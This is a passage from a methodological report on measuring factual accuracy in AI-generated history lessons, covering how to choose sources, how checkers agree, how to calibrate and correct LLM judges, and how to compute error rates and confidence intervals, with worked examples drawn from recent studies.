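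The wording can also lead the model to the wrong period. Suh and colleagues describe a participant exploring the history of thermodynamics who wanted the developments that Euler's equation of fluid dynamics had led to. The tool produced them only after he specified that he meant the period following the equation.

Suh and colleagues report that when the selected events had no direct relationship, GPT-4's output stated this and gave some context instead. They don't report how often this happened, or whether the output ever failed to state that the events were unrelated.

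Experiments on other material suggest that a leading question can do a great deal of harm. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on false claims at five levels, according to how strongly the question took the claim for granted. These are the shares of accurate answers at the two extremes:

| Model | Weakest assumption | Strongest assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
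| GPT-OSS 20B, reasoning off | 72.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 78.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning on | 78.9% | 52.9% |

Reasoning helped at both extremes, but accuracy still fell by 26 points for one model and 49 for the other. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports similar trouble with questions that contain false assumptions about politicians. KnowledgeTrail's accuracy will probably fall too, but not by the same amount, because the models in the table are small and open, and a request to relate two events is milder than the strongest wording in the test.

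A reviewer can measure this effect by including pairs of events with no known connection, just as a few made-up treaties can reveal invention. If the model supplies a cause, the reviewer can ask a neutral question instead, such as "Is there a documented connection between these events? If not, say so." The difference between the two error rates shows how much of the problem the wording creates, and that part is the easiest to fix.

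### Causes that historians dispute

The verdicts on some of the nine paragraphs marked inaccurate may have been matters of opinion. The example that Suh and colleagues print shows how difficult these judgements can be. GPT-4 wrote that the First Peloponnesian War and the Peace of Callias had further solidified Athenian power before the Parthenon was built. The checker accepted the claim about the peace but rejected the one about the war, apparently after confusing it with a later war.

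Checking the sequence of events gives a different result. The war did happen, but it lasted until about 445 BC, two years after work on the Parthenon began, and by its end Athens had lost most of what it had won on the Greek mainland. That part of the claim is at best an overstatement. The checker accepted the other part, the Peace of Callias, but historians have argued since antiquity about whether Athens and Persia ever signed it, so a careful reviewer would have flagged that part too.

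Disagreement among historians mostly makes the accuracy rate for relationships less certain. It doesn't explain why they scored lower, because the rate falls if a checker rejects any cause that some historians doubt and rises if the checker accepts any cause that some historians defend. The best protection is to set the rule before checking begins. For example, a reviewer might accept a cause if a standard work on the subject gives it as one, and add the overstatement flag if the text presents a disputed cause as settled.

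### Whether newer models still show the gap

The gap for chronological order has narrowed, and its size depends heavily on whether the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning removed the mistakes on lists of US presidents, but the best model on the Polish history exams still failed a question about which document came first.

When large models only have to restate facts, they get relations wrong about as often as they get the people or things wrong. Kochelka and colleagues sorted the errors their models made, using the language model Kimi K3 as the judge. On input that the models themselves took to be true, the large models stated a wrong relation between the right people or things in 0.7% of outputs and named a wrong person or thing in 0.6%. The small models did so in 5.2% and 2.1% of outputs, and they reversed a relation in a further 2.9%. Most of these relations, such as where someone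 was born, would count as descriptions in this report, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that large models have little trouble wording a connection once they have the right facts.

There is less evidence on cause and effect. In *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026), researchers checked the factual statements in models' explanations of video scenes against the pictures and subtitles. With the baseline method, the models fabricated 11.0% of the statements overall and 17.3% of those about physical effects. With the researchers' own method, TRACER, the figures were 4.7% and 3.3%. Statements about physical effects went from less accurate than average to more accurate, so their difficulty seems to depend at least partly on how the model approaches the task.

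A video scene is very different from a historical event like the fall of Rome, though. None of these experiments compares a current model's accuracy on causal claims with its accuracy on single facts about the same historical events, which is the comparison a history teacher would need. *HistoryBankQA* comes close, with separate tasks for dates, order and duration, but it has no task for causes, and the strongest model Mandal and colleagues tested was GPT-4o.

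Part of the gap comes from counting whole paragraphs instead of single claims, and this part will not disappear as models improve. If accuracy per claim rose from 98% to 99.5%, the share of eight-claim paragraphs without errors would rise from 85% to 96%. The gap between claim and paragraph accuracy would shrink from 13 percentage points to between three and four, but a paragraph would still be nearly eight times as likely as a single claim to contain an error.

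## Choosing reference sources and checkers

The verdict on a claim depends on which source the checker consults and how well the checker reads it. Sources contradict each other and checkers make mistakes, so a reviewer should choose both carefully before checking starts.

### Ranking sources

No single source is best for every claim. A library catalogue can show that a book exists, but not whether it influenced anyone. For most claims in a history lesson, this order works:

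1. a specialist reference work or a recent scholarly history of the subject
2. a museum, archive or public body, on its own collections and records
3. a general encyclopedia that gives its references
4. a school textbook
5. any other website, and then only as a lead to something higher on the list

Documents from the period don't have a fixed place in this order, because what they can establish varies. A checker can use the text of a treaty to establish what two states agreed to, but a government's statement about its own conduct is proof only of what the government said.

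It helps to list the acceptable sources before anyone starts searching, because otherwise the evidence is whatever page the checker happens to find. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used such a list to check 1,913 claims that language models had made when answering questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The list contained 1,397 web domains, mainly those of public bodies, universities, companies and news organisations, plus some sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. It excluded blogs, as well as two fact-checking sites whose articles might already contain the verdict. For each claim that the evidence settled, annotators recorded the page and the passage they had relied on.

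All but two of the claims had at least one page from the accepted domains, but 29% still had too little evidence to confirm or refute them. A reviewer who uses a strict list of sources can therefore expect a fair number of unverifiable claims.

One source from the top of the list is enough for a routine claim, such as the year of a well-known battle. A second is worth checking when the first contradicts the text, because marking a correct claim as wrong distorts the error rate just as missing an error does. Death tolls, causes and claims that something was the first of its kind also need two sources, because good sources often differ on them. So do claims in which a government or political movement has a stake. The two sources have to be independent, so two websites that copied a date from the same encyclopedia count as one.

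### When the source decides the verdict

For some claims, the choice of source matters more than anything the checker does afterwards. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions in a dataset called HistoricalMisinfo. Each entry pairs an account based on mainstream scholarship with one that a government or an ideological movement has promoted. Here are three of them in shortened form:

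| Event | Mainstream account | Promoted account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kyshtym disaster, 1957 | A waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. The authorities hid it. | Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident. |
| Sino-Vietnamese War, 1979 | China launched a large ground offensive into Vietnam. | China carried out a successful "self-defensive counterattack". |
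| Soviet anti-Semitic campaigns, 1948–53 | Stalin's regime targeted Jewish intellectuals and institutions. | A group of doctors, several of them Jewish, had conspired to murder Soviet officials. |

A checker's verdict on a claim can depend on the reference source. Suppose a lesson states that a nuclear accident contaminated villages in the Urals in 1957. A checker using a modern history of the Soviet Union would mark the claim correct. The same checker would find nothing if limited to Soviet newspapers from that year, and would mark the claim unverifiable.

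School textbooks can cause the same problem, although they are the obvious reference for school material. One entry in the dataset concerns Japanese textbooks, which have often omitted or played down wartime atrocities such as the Nanjing Massacre. A reviewer who used one of those books to check a lesson on the massacre would mark true claims as unverifiable.

The dataset's own accounts also need care, because Ortu and colleagues wrote them without professional historians and don't treat them as definitive. One printed entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", while its factual account dates the launch to 1968. The title may be a slip for "1960s", but a checker who took the year from it would reject a correct date.

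Checking claims one by one also misses a lot in this kind of material. When models' answers leaned away from the mainstream account, they rarely endorsed the promoted account outright (0.8% to 4.2% of such answers, depending on the model). More often they left out or softened the worst facts, or presented both accounts as equally valid. Ortu and colleagues give the example of a genocide described as "population displacement during conflict". Every claim in such a text may pass, so the codebook's list of required points for catching omissions matters most here.

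### Recording silence and disagreement

The codebook has a verdict for unverifiable claims but nothing for disputed ones, on which good sources disagree. The simplest addition is a "disputed" flag, so that the checker still has to reach a verdict:

| What the checker finds | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| The sources don't settle the claim. | Unverifiable, with a list of the sources searched |
| Specialists disagree, and the text reports this. | Correct, with the disputed flag |
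| Specialists disagree, and the text presents one defensible view as settled. | Correct, with the disputed and overstatement flags |
| Specialists agree, but a government or movement denies it. | Correct or wrong, following the specialists, with no flag |
| The answer has changed over time. | The verdict that held on a stated date |

The fourth row prevents a campaign of denial from getting a well-documented atrocity labelled "disputed". The last row matters less for ancient Rome than for current affairs, but Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change, and they tied every label to a date. A claim about "the longest-serving head of state" also needs a date.

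Claims that something has *not* happened need a separate rule, because no source lists, for example, everything a weather agency has never announced. Niwa's annotators marked such a claim as supported if the event appeared nowhere in the candidate pages. This is reasonable only if those pages would almost certainly have mentioned the event if it had happened.

### A mistaken verdict on the Parthenon

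A checker can also pick a good source and look up the wrong thing. In the study by Suh and colleagues, one sentence credited the First Peloponnesian War with strengthening Athens before the Parthenon was built. The checker looked up the later Peloponnesian War, which began in 431 BC, and rejected the sentence.

The fairest verdict on the sentence is probably still "wrong as written", with the overstatement flag, though this is a closer question. In its defence, Athens won control of neighbouring Boeotia and forced the island of Aegina into its alliance in the early years of the right war. But Boeotia broke away at about the time building began, and under the Thirty Years' Peace, which ended the war in 446/445, Athens also gave up Achaea, Troezen and two ports near Megara. Athens kept its naval empire, but it had largely built that before the war. "Early victories in the war extended Athenian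 power" would be fine. The claim about the Peace of Callias, which the checker accepted, needs both the disputed and the overstatement flags.

The count of 52 accurate paragraphs out of 61 is therefore still correct, though for a different reason. A reviewer who accepted the sentence and found no other fault would count 53, or 86.9% instead of 85.2%. More worryingly, Suh and colleagues print only three explanations of errors, and one is mistaken. If the checker had noted which article the date of 431 BC came from, a second reader could have spotted the mix-up quickly.

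### Two checkers and an adjudicator

Even specialists miss many factual errors. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level experts to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among them, 120 of which contained a planted error. The experts judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, while rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84%. These figures imply that the experts caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, probably near the lower end if they did well on the sound claims.

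Research reports are harder to check than school timelines, so these numbers shouldn't be applied directly to timelines. But they are strong evidence against relying on one reader.

The standard safeguard is blind double rating. Two people check the same claims separately, without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing which model wrote the text. Where they disagree, a third person, the adjudicator, reviews the evidence each recorded and decides. If the budget doesn't cover checking every claim twice, having both people check a random subset will still show how often they disagree.

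Niwa and colleagues used three annotators per claim and a rule that settled 98% of the labels without discussion. A verdict with evidence overrode "not enough information", even if only one annotator had found a passage. This makes sense because one good passage is better evidence than two failed searches. But that annotator may have misread the passage, as happened with the date of 431 BC, so an adjudicator should open the source when only one annotator found evidence. Each claim cost about $7.50 and took nine minutes, counting all three people.

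Experts judge claims much more accurately when they have an argument to examine. In three further rounds, Huang and colleagues showed their experts the verdicts and reasons of increasingly capable AI checkers, and the experts' accuracy on the 143 claims rose to 90.9%. In the published breakdown of these decisions, experts switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 22.4% of cases and gave up a right answer in only 2.8%. It therefore makes sense to show people an AI's verdict, but only after they have recorded their own, because otherwise there is no way to tell how often they would have missed the error alone.

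A reviewer can also test the checkers with planted errors, by changing the year or name in twenty or thirty correct claims and mixing these in with the rest. This gives a direct estimate of the share of errors that each checker catches. The reviewer has to remove the altered claims before calculating the error rate.

### Agreement when errors are rare

Researchers usually report how well two checkers agree as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

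kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two checkers each go through 1,000 claims and each flag 30 as wrong:

| | Second checker flags it | Second checker passes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First checker flags it | 10 | 20 |
| First checker passes it | 20 | 950 |

The two checkers agree on 960 claims, or 96%. But two people who each flagged 3% of claims at random would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), so kappa is only (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31. If half of the claims had been wrong, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92.

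Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one verdict dominates. For the table above, it is about 0.96. Ortu and colleagues report that their three LLM judges agreed 77.7% of the time on whether an answer was closer to the mainstream account, with an AC1 of 0.656. Kappa calculated from the same published figures would be about 0.36, which would lead readers to a quite different conclusion about how well the judges agreed.

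The table is more useful than either statistic, though both are correct. It shows that the checkers agreed on just 10 of the 50 claims that anyone flagged, which AC1 doesn't show at all. It also allows a rough estimate of how many errors both checkers missed. If all 50 flagged claims are real errors, each checker found only a third of the errors that the other found. Two such checkers would both miss about four errors in nine, so the text probably contains around 90 errors, 40 of them among the 950 claims that both passed. This assumes that all errors are equally easy to spot. If some are hard for everyone, the true number is higher.

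### One verdict for a whole text

Checkers who give one verdict to a whole passage seem to make a more systematic mistake. Under the usual rule, a summary is faithful to its source only if every sentence is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people who label summaries apply this rule or accept a summary when most of it is right.

They took four widely used collections of summaries, in which each summary has a single human label, and had five open models judge every sentence separately. They then combined the sentence verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict rule, so one bad sentence gives the whole summary a 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with one bad sentence out of three gets 0.67. If people follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

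Mostly, they correlated better with the mean. These are the results for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, together with the number of judges for which the mean did better:

| Collection | Summaries | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges favouring the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
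| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The judges' mistakes could affect this result, because a single false alarm changes the minimum far more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated how inaccurate a judge could be before this alone would produce the pattern. All five judges stayed under that limit on 492 sentences that a person labelled by hand. Zhang and colleagues also found by simulation that the two correlations on DiverSumm would be equal even if people had averaged in 40% of cases, so small gaps like those for AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't show that the labels are sound.

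The hand check is the most convincing part. It covered summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 40% in AggreFact-Other, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. An annotator reviewed up to 25 from each collection and confirmed that the flagged sentence was unfaithful in 61 of 78 cases (78%): 10 of 13 in AggreFact-CNN, 22 of 28 in AggreFact-Other, 5 of 10 in DiverSumm and 24 of 27 in HaluEval.

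These are small numbers from one review, and some of the confirmed errors were stray website text rather than false statements. The summaries were also checked against a source document, which is easier than checking a lesson against the world. But the same thing could easily have happened with KnowledgeTrail's 48 descriptions, some of which may have been long. Length may not be the main cause, since the collection with the shortest summaries had the most suspicious labels. In a smaller test, the pattern also appeared within single sentences, which is another reason to give each atomic claim its own verdict.

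### How an LLM judge with search works

Human checking is slow, so many researchers use a language model instead. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, which has four steps. First, one model splits the text into claims. A search tool then looks up each claim, in this paper taking the top five passages from Wikipedia or the top ten Google results. A second model decides whether the search results support the claim. Finally, the program combines the verdicts, and a sentence passes only if all of its claims do.

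With a small model trained to do the splitting, this setup averaged an F1 score of about 72 out of 100 over six tests, two points higher than the same model scored with an earlier set of splitting instructions.

Search snippets are often too short to settle a difficult claim. The checker that Huang and colleagues built, DeepFact-Eval, first reads the whole report for context. It then writes several search queries, summarises the documents it finds, and asks follow-up questions about details that the summaries left out. If the evidence is still too thin, it searches again. The published scores make it possible to work out roughly how this checker and two older ones behaved on the same 621 claims, where an "error" is any claim that the evidence fails to support:

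| Checker | Errors caught | Correct claims passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE (search snippets, GPT-4.1) | about 80% | 41% |
| GPT-Researcher (GPT-4.1) | about 22% | 99% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | about 80% | 92% |

SAFE tended to reject claims when its search failed, while GPT-Researcher accepted pages as evidence just for being on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval is clearly better than both, but its 92% accuracy is still too low for checking material that is already fairly accurate. Among 1,000 claims with 20 errors, it would flag about 16 of the errors along with 80 correct claims, so a person would still have to review the flagged claims.

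It did better on simpler claims, with 84.6% accuracy on SciFact, an established set of scientific claims. That rose to an estimated 94.7% after the researchers re-examined the cases where it disagreed with the official label. They didn't re-examine the cases where it agreed, so the estimate could only go up.

Niwa and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 to label claims as supported, refuted or undecidable. The models had F1 scores of 55 and 60 from memory alone, 77 and 75 when given the passage that settled the claim, and 70 and 71 when given excerpts from up to ten pages to choose from. A judge without search is therefore a poor choice for checking facts. Both models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on side details, by 4 and 10 percentage points, although the 4-point gap could be due to chance.

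Four smaller open models also began to accept almost every claim when Niwa and colleagues showed them the full answer around it. LLM-jp-4, for example, labelled 54% of claims as supported without the full answer and 93% with it, despite an instruction to judge only the target claim. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected, but it is still sensible to give a judge one self-contained claim at a time.

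The choice of judge can also change the result more than the choice of model being tested. In Ortu's study, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's answers that strayed from the mainstream account was 8%, 17% or 28%, depending on which of three judges scored them. All three judges ranked the weakest and strongest models the same way, so a judge may be good enough for comparing models even when its absolute rate means little.

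### Teachers and an automated judge at Oak

There is less evidence from schools. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of lesson materials in England, has a lesson-planning assistant called Aila. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes how Oak used GPT-4o to score nearly 5,000 of Aila's lessons on 24 criteria. To test the scores, experienced teachers rated 311 multiple-choice questions on one criterion, whether the wrong answers were similar enough to the right one to be challenging.

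GPT-4o was much stricter than the teachers. On a five-point scale, it gave the same score in 19% of cases and a lower one in 75%. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.17. After Clark and colleagues rewrote GPT-4o's instructions using the teachers' reasons and some of their examples, exact agreement rose to 27% and weighted kappa to 0.32.

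That is still weak agreement, and the improvement may be overstated, because the researchers seem to have measured it on the same questions they used to rewrite the instructions. Only one teacher rated each question, so the study also can't show how well two teachers would have agreed. More importantly, this was a test of quiz design. One of Oak's 24 criteria is whether the quiz answers are factual, but Clark and colleagues report no comparison with teachers on that criterion. The study is a good reason to compare any automated judge with teachers before relying on it, but it doesn't show how well such a judge finds false statements.

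### Whether models share mistakes

A judge is of little use if it makes the same factual errors as the model that wrote the lesson. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence on whether models share errors. They built timelines for 156 little-known people from a collection of writings on Black history, removed one event at a time, and asked 19 models to fill the gap. All 19 succeeded on only 2.2% of the events, while at least ten models failed on 59.1%.

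For a typical pair of models, both failed on 60% to 70% of the events that at least one got wrong. Models were wrong roughly 60% of the time, so the overlap would be about 43% if they failed independently. This suggests that they tend to fail on the same events. But guessing a missing event is a very different task from checking a stated one, and some events would have been hard for anyone to guess.

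In Zhang's hand check, which tests something closer to a judge's job, the annotator could not confirm an error in 17 of the 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged. So a unanimous vote among five models is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be, especially since three of the five belonged to the same family. Using a judge from a different company should help a little, but requiring the judge to quote a source should help more, because a person can then check the quotation.

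### Correcting a judge's count

If a judge flags 6% of claims, the error rate is probably not 6%. The flags include some correct claims, and some errors have no flag. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the usual correction, which epidemiologists have used for imperfect medical tests since 1978. The share of claims flagged is made up of the errors that the judge catches and the correct claims that it wrongly flags:

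share flagged = (catch rate × error rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate))

Solving this for the error rate gives:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of all claims, catching 70% of the errors and wrongly flagging 3% of the correct claims. The estimated error rate is then (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03), or about 4.5%. At that rate, 1,000 claims would contain about 45 errors, of which the judge would catch 31 and miss 14. It would also wrongly flag 29 correct claims, so nearly half of its 60 flags would be false alarms.

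The catch rate and false-alarm rate have to come from a calibration set, a sample of claims that people have also checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate these rates and include the calibration's uncertainty in the final result. That uncertainty can be large. When errors are rare, the estimate depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If the judge in the example wrongly flagged 5% of correct claims instead of 3%, the estimated error rate would fall from 4.5% to 1.5%. If it caught 60% of errors instead of 70%, the estimate would rise only to 5.3%.

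*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how little data a checker's calibration can rest on. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments made a similar point, and calibrated it on 164 pairs. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 different ones. They then used these results to correct for its errors in a set of 65,704 pairs. Three wrong matches in 94 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 9%. Their confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, but the method also assumes that the judge is equally reliable across the whole set. In a history lesson, a judge may well be more accurate on dates than on causes, so each kind of claim needs its own calibration.

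The correction also fails when the judge flags errors hardly more often than it flags correct claims. The denominator is then close to zero, so small changes in the measured rates can change the result greatly, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. That paper also describes an alternative that starts from the human result. Suppose people check a random 300 of 3,000 claims and find errors in 4%. The judge flags 5% of those 300 but 6% of all 3,000, which suggests that the 300 have a slightly lower error rate than the full set. The simplest version of the method adds the one-point difference to the human result, giving 5%. A fuller version adds only part of the difference if the judge is unreliable.

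A judge's results are hardest to interpret when it flags nothing, because the text may be flawless or the judge may have missed its errors. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), no correction can distinguish between these possibilities without independent human checks, so someone should still read a random sample of the claims the judge passed.

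## Counting errors and reporting the rate

Once the checkers have finished, the reviewer has to summarise their verdicts as a rate. There are several sensible ways to do this, and the choice can change which of two models appears more accurate.

### Four measures and two models

In this invented example, Model A and Model B each write one paragraph on each of the same ten topics. Model A's paragraphs have 150 words and 10 claims each, and Model B's have 80 words and 8 claims each. A reviewer finds six errors in Model A's text, four on topic 3 and two on topic 8. The reviewer finds four errors in Model B's text, one each on topics 2, 5, 6 and 9.

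The reviewer also scores each error for severity, giving 1 point for a slip, such as a year that is off by one, and 5 points for a serious error, such as a treaty that never existed. Model A makes five slips and one serious error, while Model B makes two of each.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim-level rate (share of claims that are correct) | 94 of 100, or 94% | 76 of 80, or 95% | B |
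| Response-level rate (share of paragraphs with no error) | 8 of 10, or 80% | 6 of 10, or 60% | A |
| Errors per 1,000 words | 4.0 | 5.0 | A |
| Severity points per paragraph | 1.0 | 1.2 | A |

Model B has a slightly lower error rate per claim, but Model A has far more paragraphs without errors. This is because Model A's errors are all in two paragraphs, while each of Model B's errors is in a different paragraph.

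The severity result depends on the weights. If a serious error counted for 2 points instead of 5, Model A would score 0.7 points per paragraph and Model B 0.6, so Model B would have the better score. At 3 points they would tie. A reviewer should set the weights before checking starts and publish the number of errors at each severity level, so readers can apply their own weights.

Linked errors can also change which model ranks higher. If the four errors on topic 3 all follow from one wrong date, Model A made three underlying mistakes, one fewer than Model B.

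The best measure depends on who needs it. The claim-level error rate suits readers judging how far to trust a single statement, but it varies with how finely the reviewer splits the text. If one tool splits a text into twice as many claims as another, the same 100 errors produce half the error rate. A model can also lower its claim-level error rate by adding unnecessary facts that are easy to get right.

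The response-level rate, meaning the share of responses with no errors, is more relevant to a pupil who will read one paragraph. It falls as paragraphs get longer, even if each claim is equally reliable, so it is only fair to compare responses of similar length. Errors per thousand words help an editor estimate how much correction a textbook chapter will need, although vague filler lowers the figure.

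For most teaching material, it is probably best to publish the claim-level rate, the response-level rate and the average number of claims per response.

### What to divide by

A model that declines to answer can look worse or better depending on the denominator. Kalai and colleagues give results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
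| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly overall, but GPT-5-thinking-mini is right on 46% of the questions it answers, compared with 24% for o4-mini. For teaching material, the number of wrong answers matters most, because a teacher can see a gap and fill it but may not notice a false date.

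Unverifiable claims can change the accuracy rate even more. In the most obscure encyclopedia articles that Saeed and Razniewski checked, sources supported 56% of the claims, contradicted 1% and did not settle the other 43%. Accuracy is 98% when calculated over the settled claims and 56% over all claims. The true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 99%. The codebook leaves unverifiable claims out of the accuracy rate, so a reviewer who follows it must also report the percentage of claims that were unverifiable.

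### Recomputing KnowledgeTrail's rates

Suh and colleagues calculated a rate for each participant's session and reported the average of those rates, so every session counts equally, however much the participant generated. In a pooled rate, long sessions have more influence.

Suppose one participant generates two relationship paragraphs, both correct, and another generates eight, six of them correct. The pooled rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The session average is the mean of 100% and 75%, or 87.5%.

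KnowledgeTrail's counts give a pooled accuracy rate of 97.9% for whether events happened and 85.2% for relationship paragraphs. The reported rates, 98.3% and 87.0%, are session averages. Both kinds of rate are legitimate, but the pooled rate describes a paragraph picked at random from everything the tool wrote, while the session average describes what a typical participant saw. The session averages are higher here because participants who generated more tended to have a larger share of errors.

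The figures for years have a different problem, because they count some invented events as having a correct year. There were nine invented events but only eight wrong years, so at least one invented event must have passed the check on years. An example that Suh and colleagues print raises that minimum to two. The launch of PlayStation VR was a real event with a wrong year, so at most seven of the wrong years can belong to invented events.

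Scoring dates only for real events, as the codebook requires, avoids this. It also helps to report how many entries have both the event and the year right. For KnowledgeTrail, the published counts allow only a range:

- Among the 415 real events, between 407 and 414 had the right year (98.1% to 99.8%).
- Among all 424 entries, between 407 and 414 had both parts right (96.0% to 97.6%).

The low end applies if all eight wrong years belong to real events, and the high end applies if only the one for PlayStation VR does. Both ranges hold only if the checkers found every wrong year. A student copying an entry into an essay needs both the event and the year to be right, so the range for all 424 entries is more useful than either of the published 98% figures.

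### Adding a confidence interval

Another 61 relationship paragraphs from the same tool would probably not contain exactly 52 correct ones. A 95% confidence interval allows for this variation between samples. If reviewers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval is a good method for shares. It includes every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising. If the true rate were 74.3%, a set of 61 paragraphs would contain 45.3 correct ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(61 × 0.743 × 0.257), or about 3.4. The observed 52 is 1.96 standard deviations above that average, which is the cut-off for a 95% interval, so 74.3% is the lowest rate the interval includes. The same reasoning gives 92.0% as the highest, so the interval for relationship paragraphs is about 74% to 92%.

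This formula gives both ends at once:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items and z is 1.96.

Many introductory textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), but it is unreliable when a sample contains no errors. For the 48 correct descriptions, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, but 48 paragraphs can't prove that GPT-4 never makes a mistake. The Wilson interval is about 93% to 100%. To see why the lower end is reasonable, suppose the true rate were 92.6%. The chance of 48 correct descriptions in a row would then be 0.926^48, or about 2.5%, which is unlikely but possible. As a rule of thumb, after n items with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 6% in this case.

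These intervals treat items as independent. To allow for clustering, a reviewer should divide the sample size by the design effect before applying the formula. The last column of this table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between items from the same participant:

| What the study checked | Correct | Pooled rate | Session average, as reported | 95% interval, items independent | 95% interval, correlation 0.2 |
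| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the event happened | 415 of 424 | 97.9% | 98.3% | 96% to 99% | 90% to over 99% |
| Whether its year was right | 416 of 424 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96% to 99% | 90% to over 99% |
| Descriptions | 48 of 48 | 100% | 100% | 93% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
| Relationship paragraphs | 52 of 61 | 85.2% | 87.0% | 74% to 92% | 70% to 94% |

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, because Suh and colleagues don't publish results for each session. Anyone who has those results can use the bootstrap instead. For KnowledgeTrail, this means drawing twelve sessions at random from the original twelve, allowing repeats, and recalculating the pooled rate. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of those rates gives the interval. With only twelve sessions, this interval is usually a little too narrow.

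A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for mistakes by the checkers or for topics that nobody asked about.

### Whether chance explains the relationship errors

All nine inaccurate paragraphs in KnowledgeTrail were relationship paragraphs. If descriptions and relationship paragraphs were equally likely to contain an error, the chance that the first inaccurate paragraph is a relationship paragraph would be 61/109. For the second it would be 60/108, because one relationship paragraph is already taken, and so on. Multiplying the nine fractions gives a chance of about 0.004 that all nine are relationship paragraphs.

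That would make chance a poor explanation, but it again assumes that errors are independent. Eight of the nine errors seem to come from the study's first eight participants, and only one from the 22 paragraphs of the four later participants, so the errors may well have come mostly from a few people's topics.

With a correlation of 0.2, the sample provides about as much information as 34 independent relationship paragraphs and 30 independent descriptions, with about five errors. The same calculation then gives roughly 4 in 100. This rough adjustment shows how much the correlation weakens the evidence.

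### Comparing models and planning the sample

When two models answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt is better than comparing the separate intervals for their error rates, because some topics are hard for every model. The prompts that help distinguish the models are those on which only one made an error.

The invented example has six such topics. Model B made the error on four and Model A on two. If the models were equally reliable, each topic would be like a coin toss, and six tosses split at least as unevenly as four to two 69% of the time. Ten paragraphs are therefore far too few to conclude that Model A writes more clean paragraphs. If the same proportions held over 100 topics, the split would be 40 to 20, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

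A reviewer can estimate the necessary sample size before starting:

number of items ≈ 3.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

The sample size a reviewer needs depends on the expected error rate and the margin of error they will accept. Measuring a claim error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 independent claims. Halving the margin to half a point raises this to about 3,000. If about 15% of paragraphs contain an error, 200 independent paragraphs are enough for a margin of five percentage points. The reviewer then multiplies each number by the design effect to account for claims or paragraphs that are not independent.

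### Error rates published by OpenAI

Some AI developers measure how often their own models make factual errors. OpenAI has published two error rates in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card from August, these are the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one. A language model with web access grades the responses.

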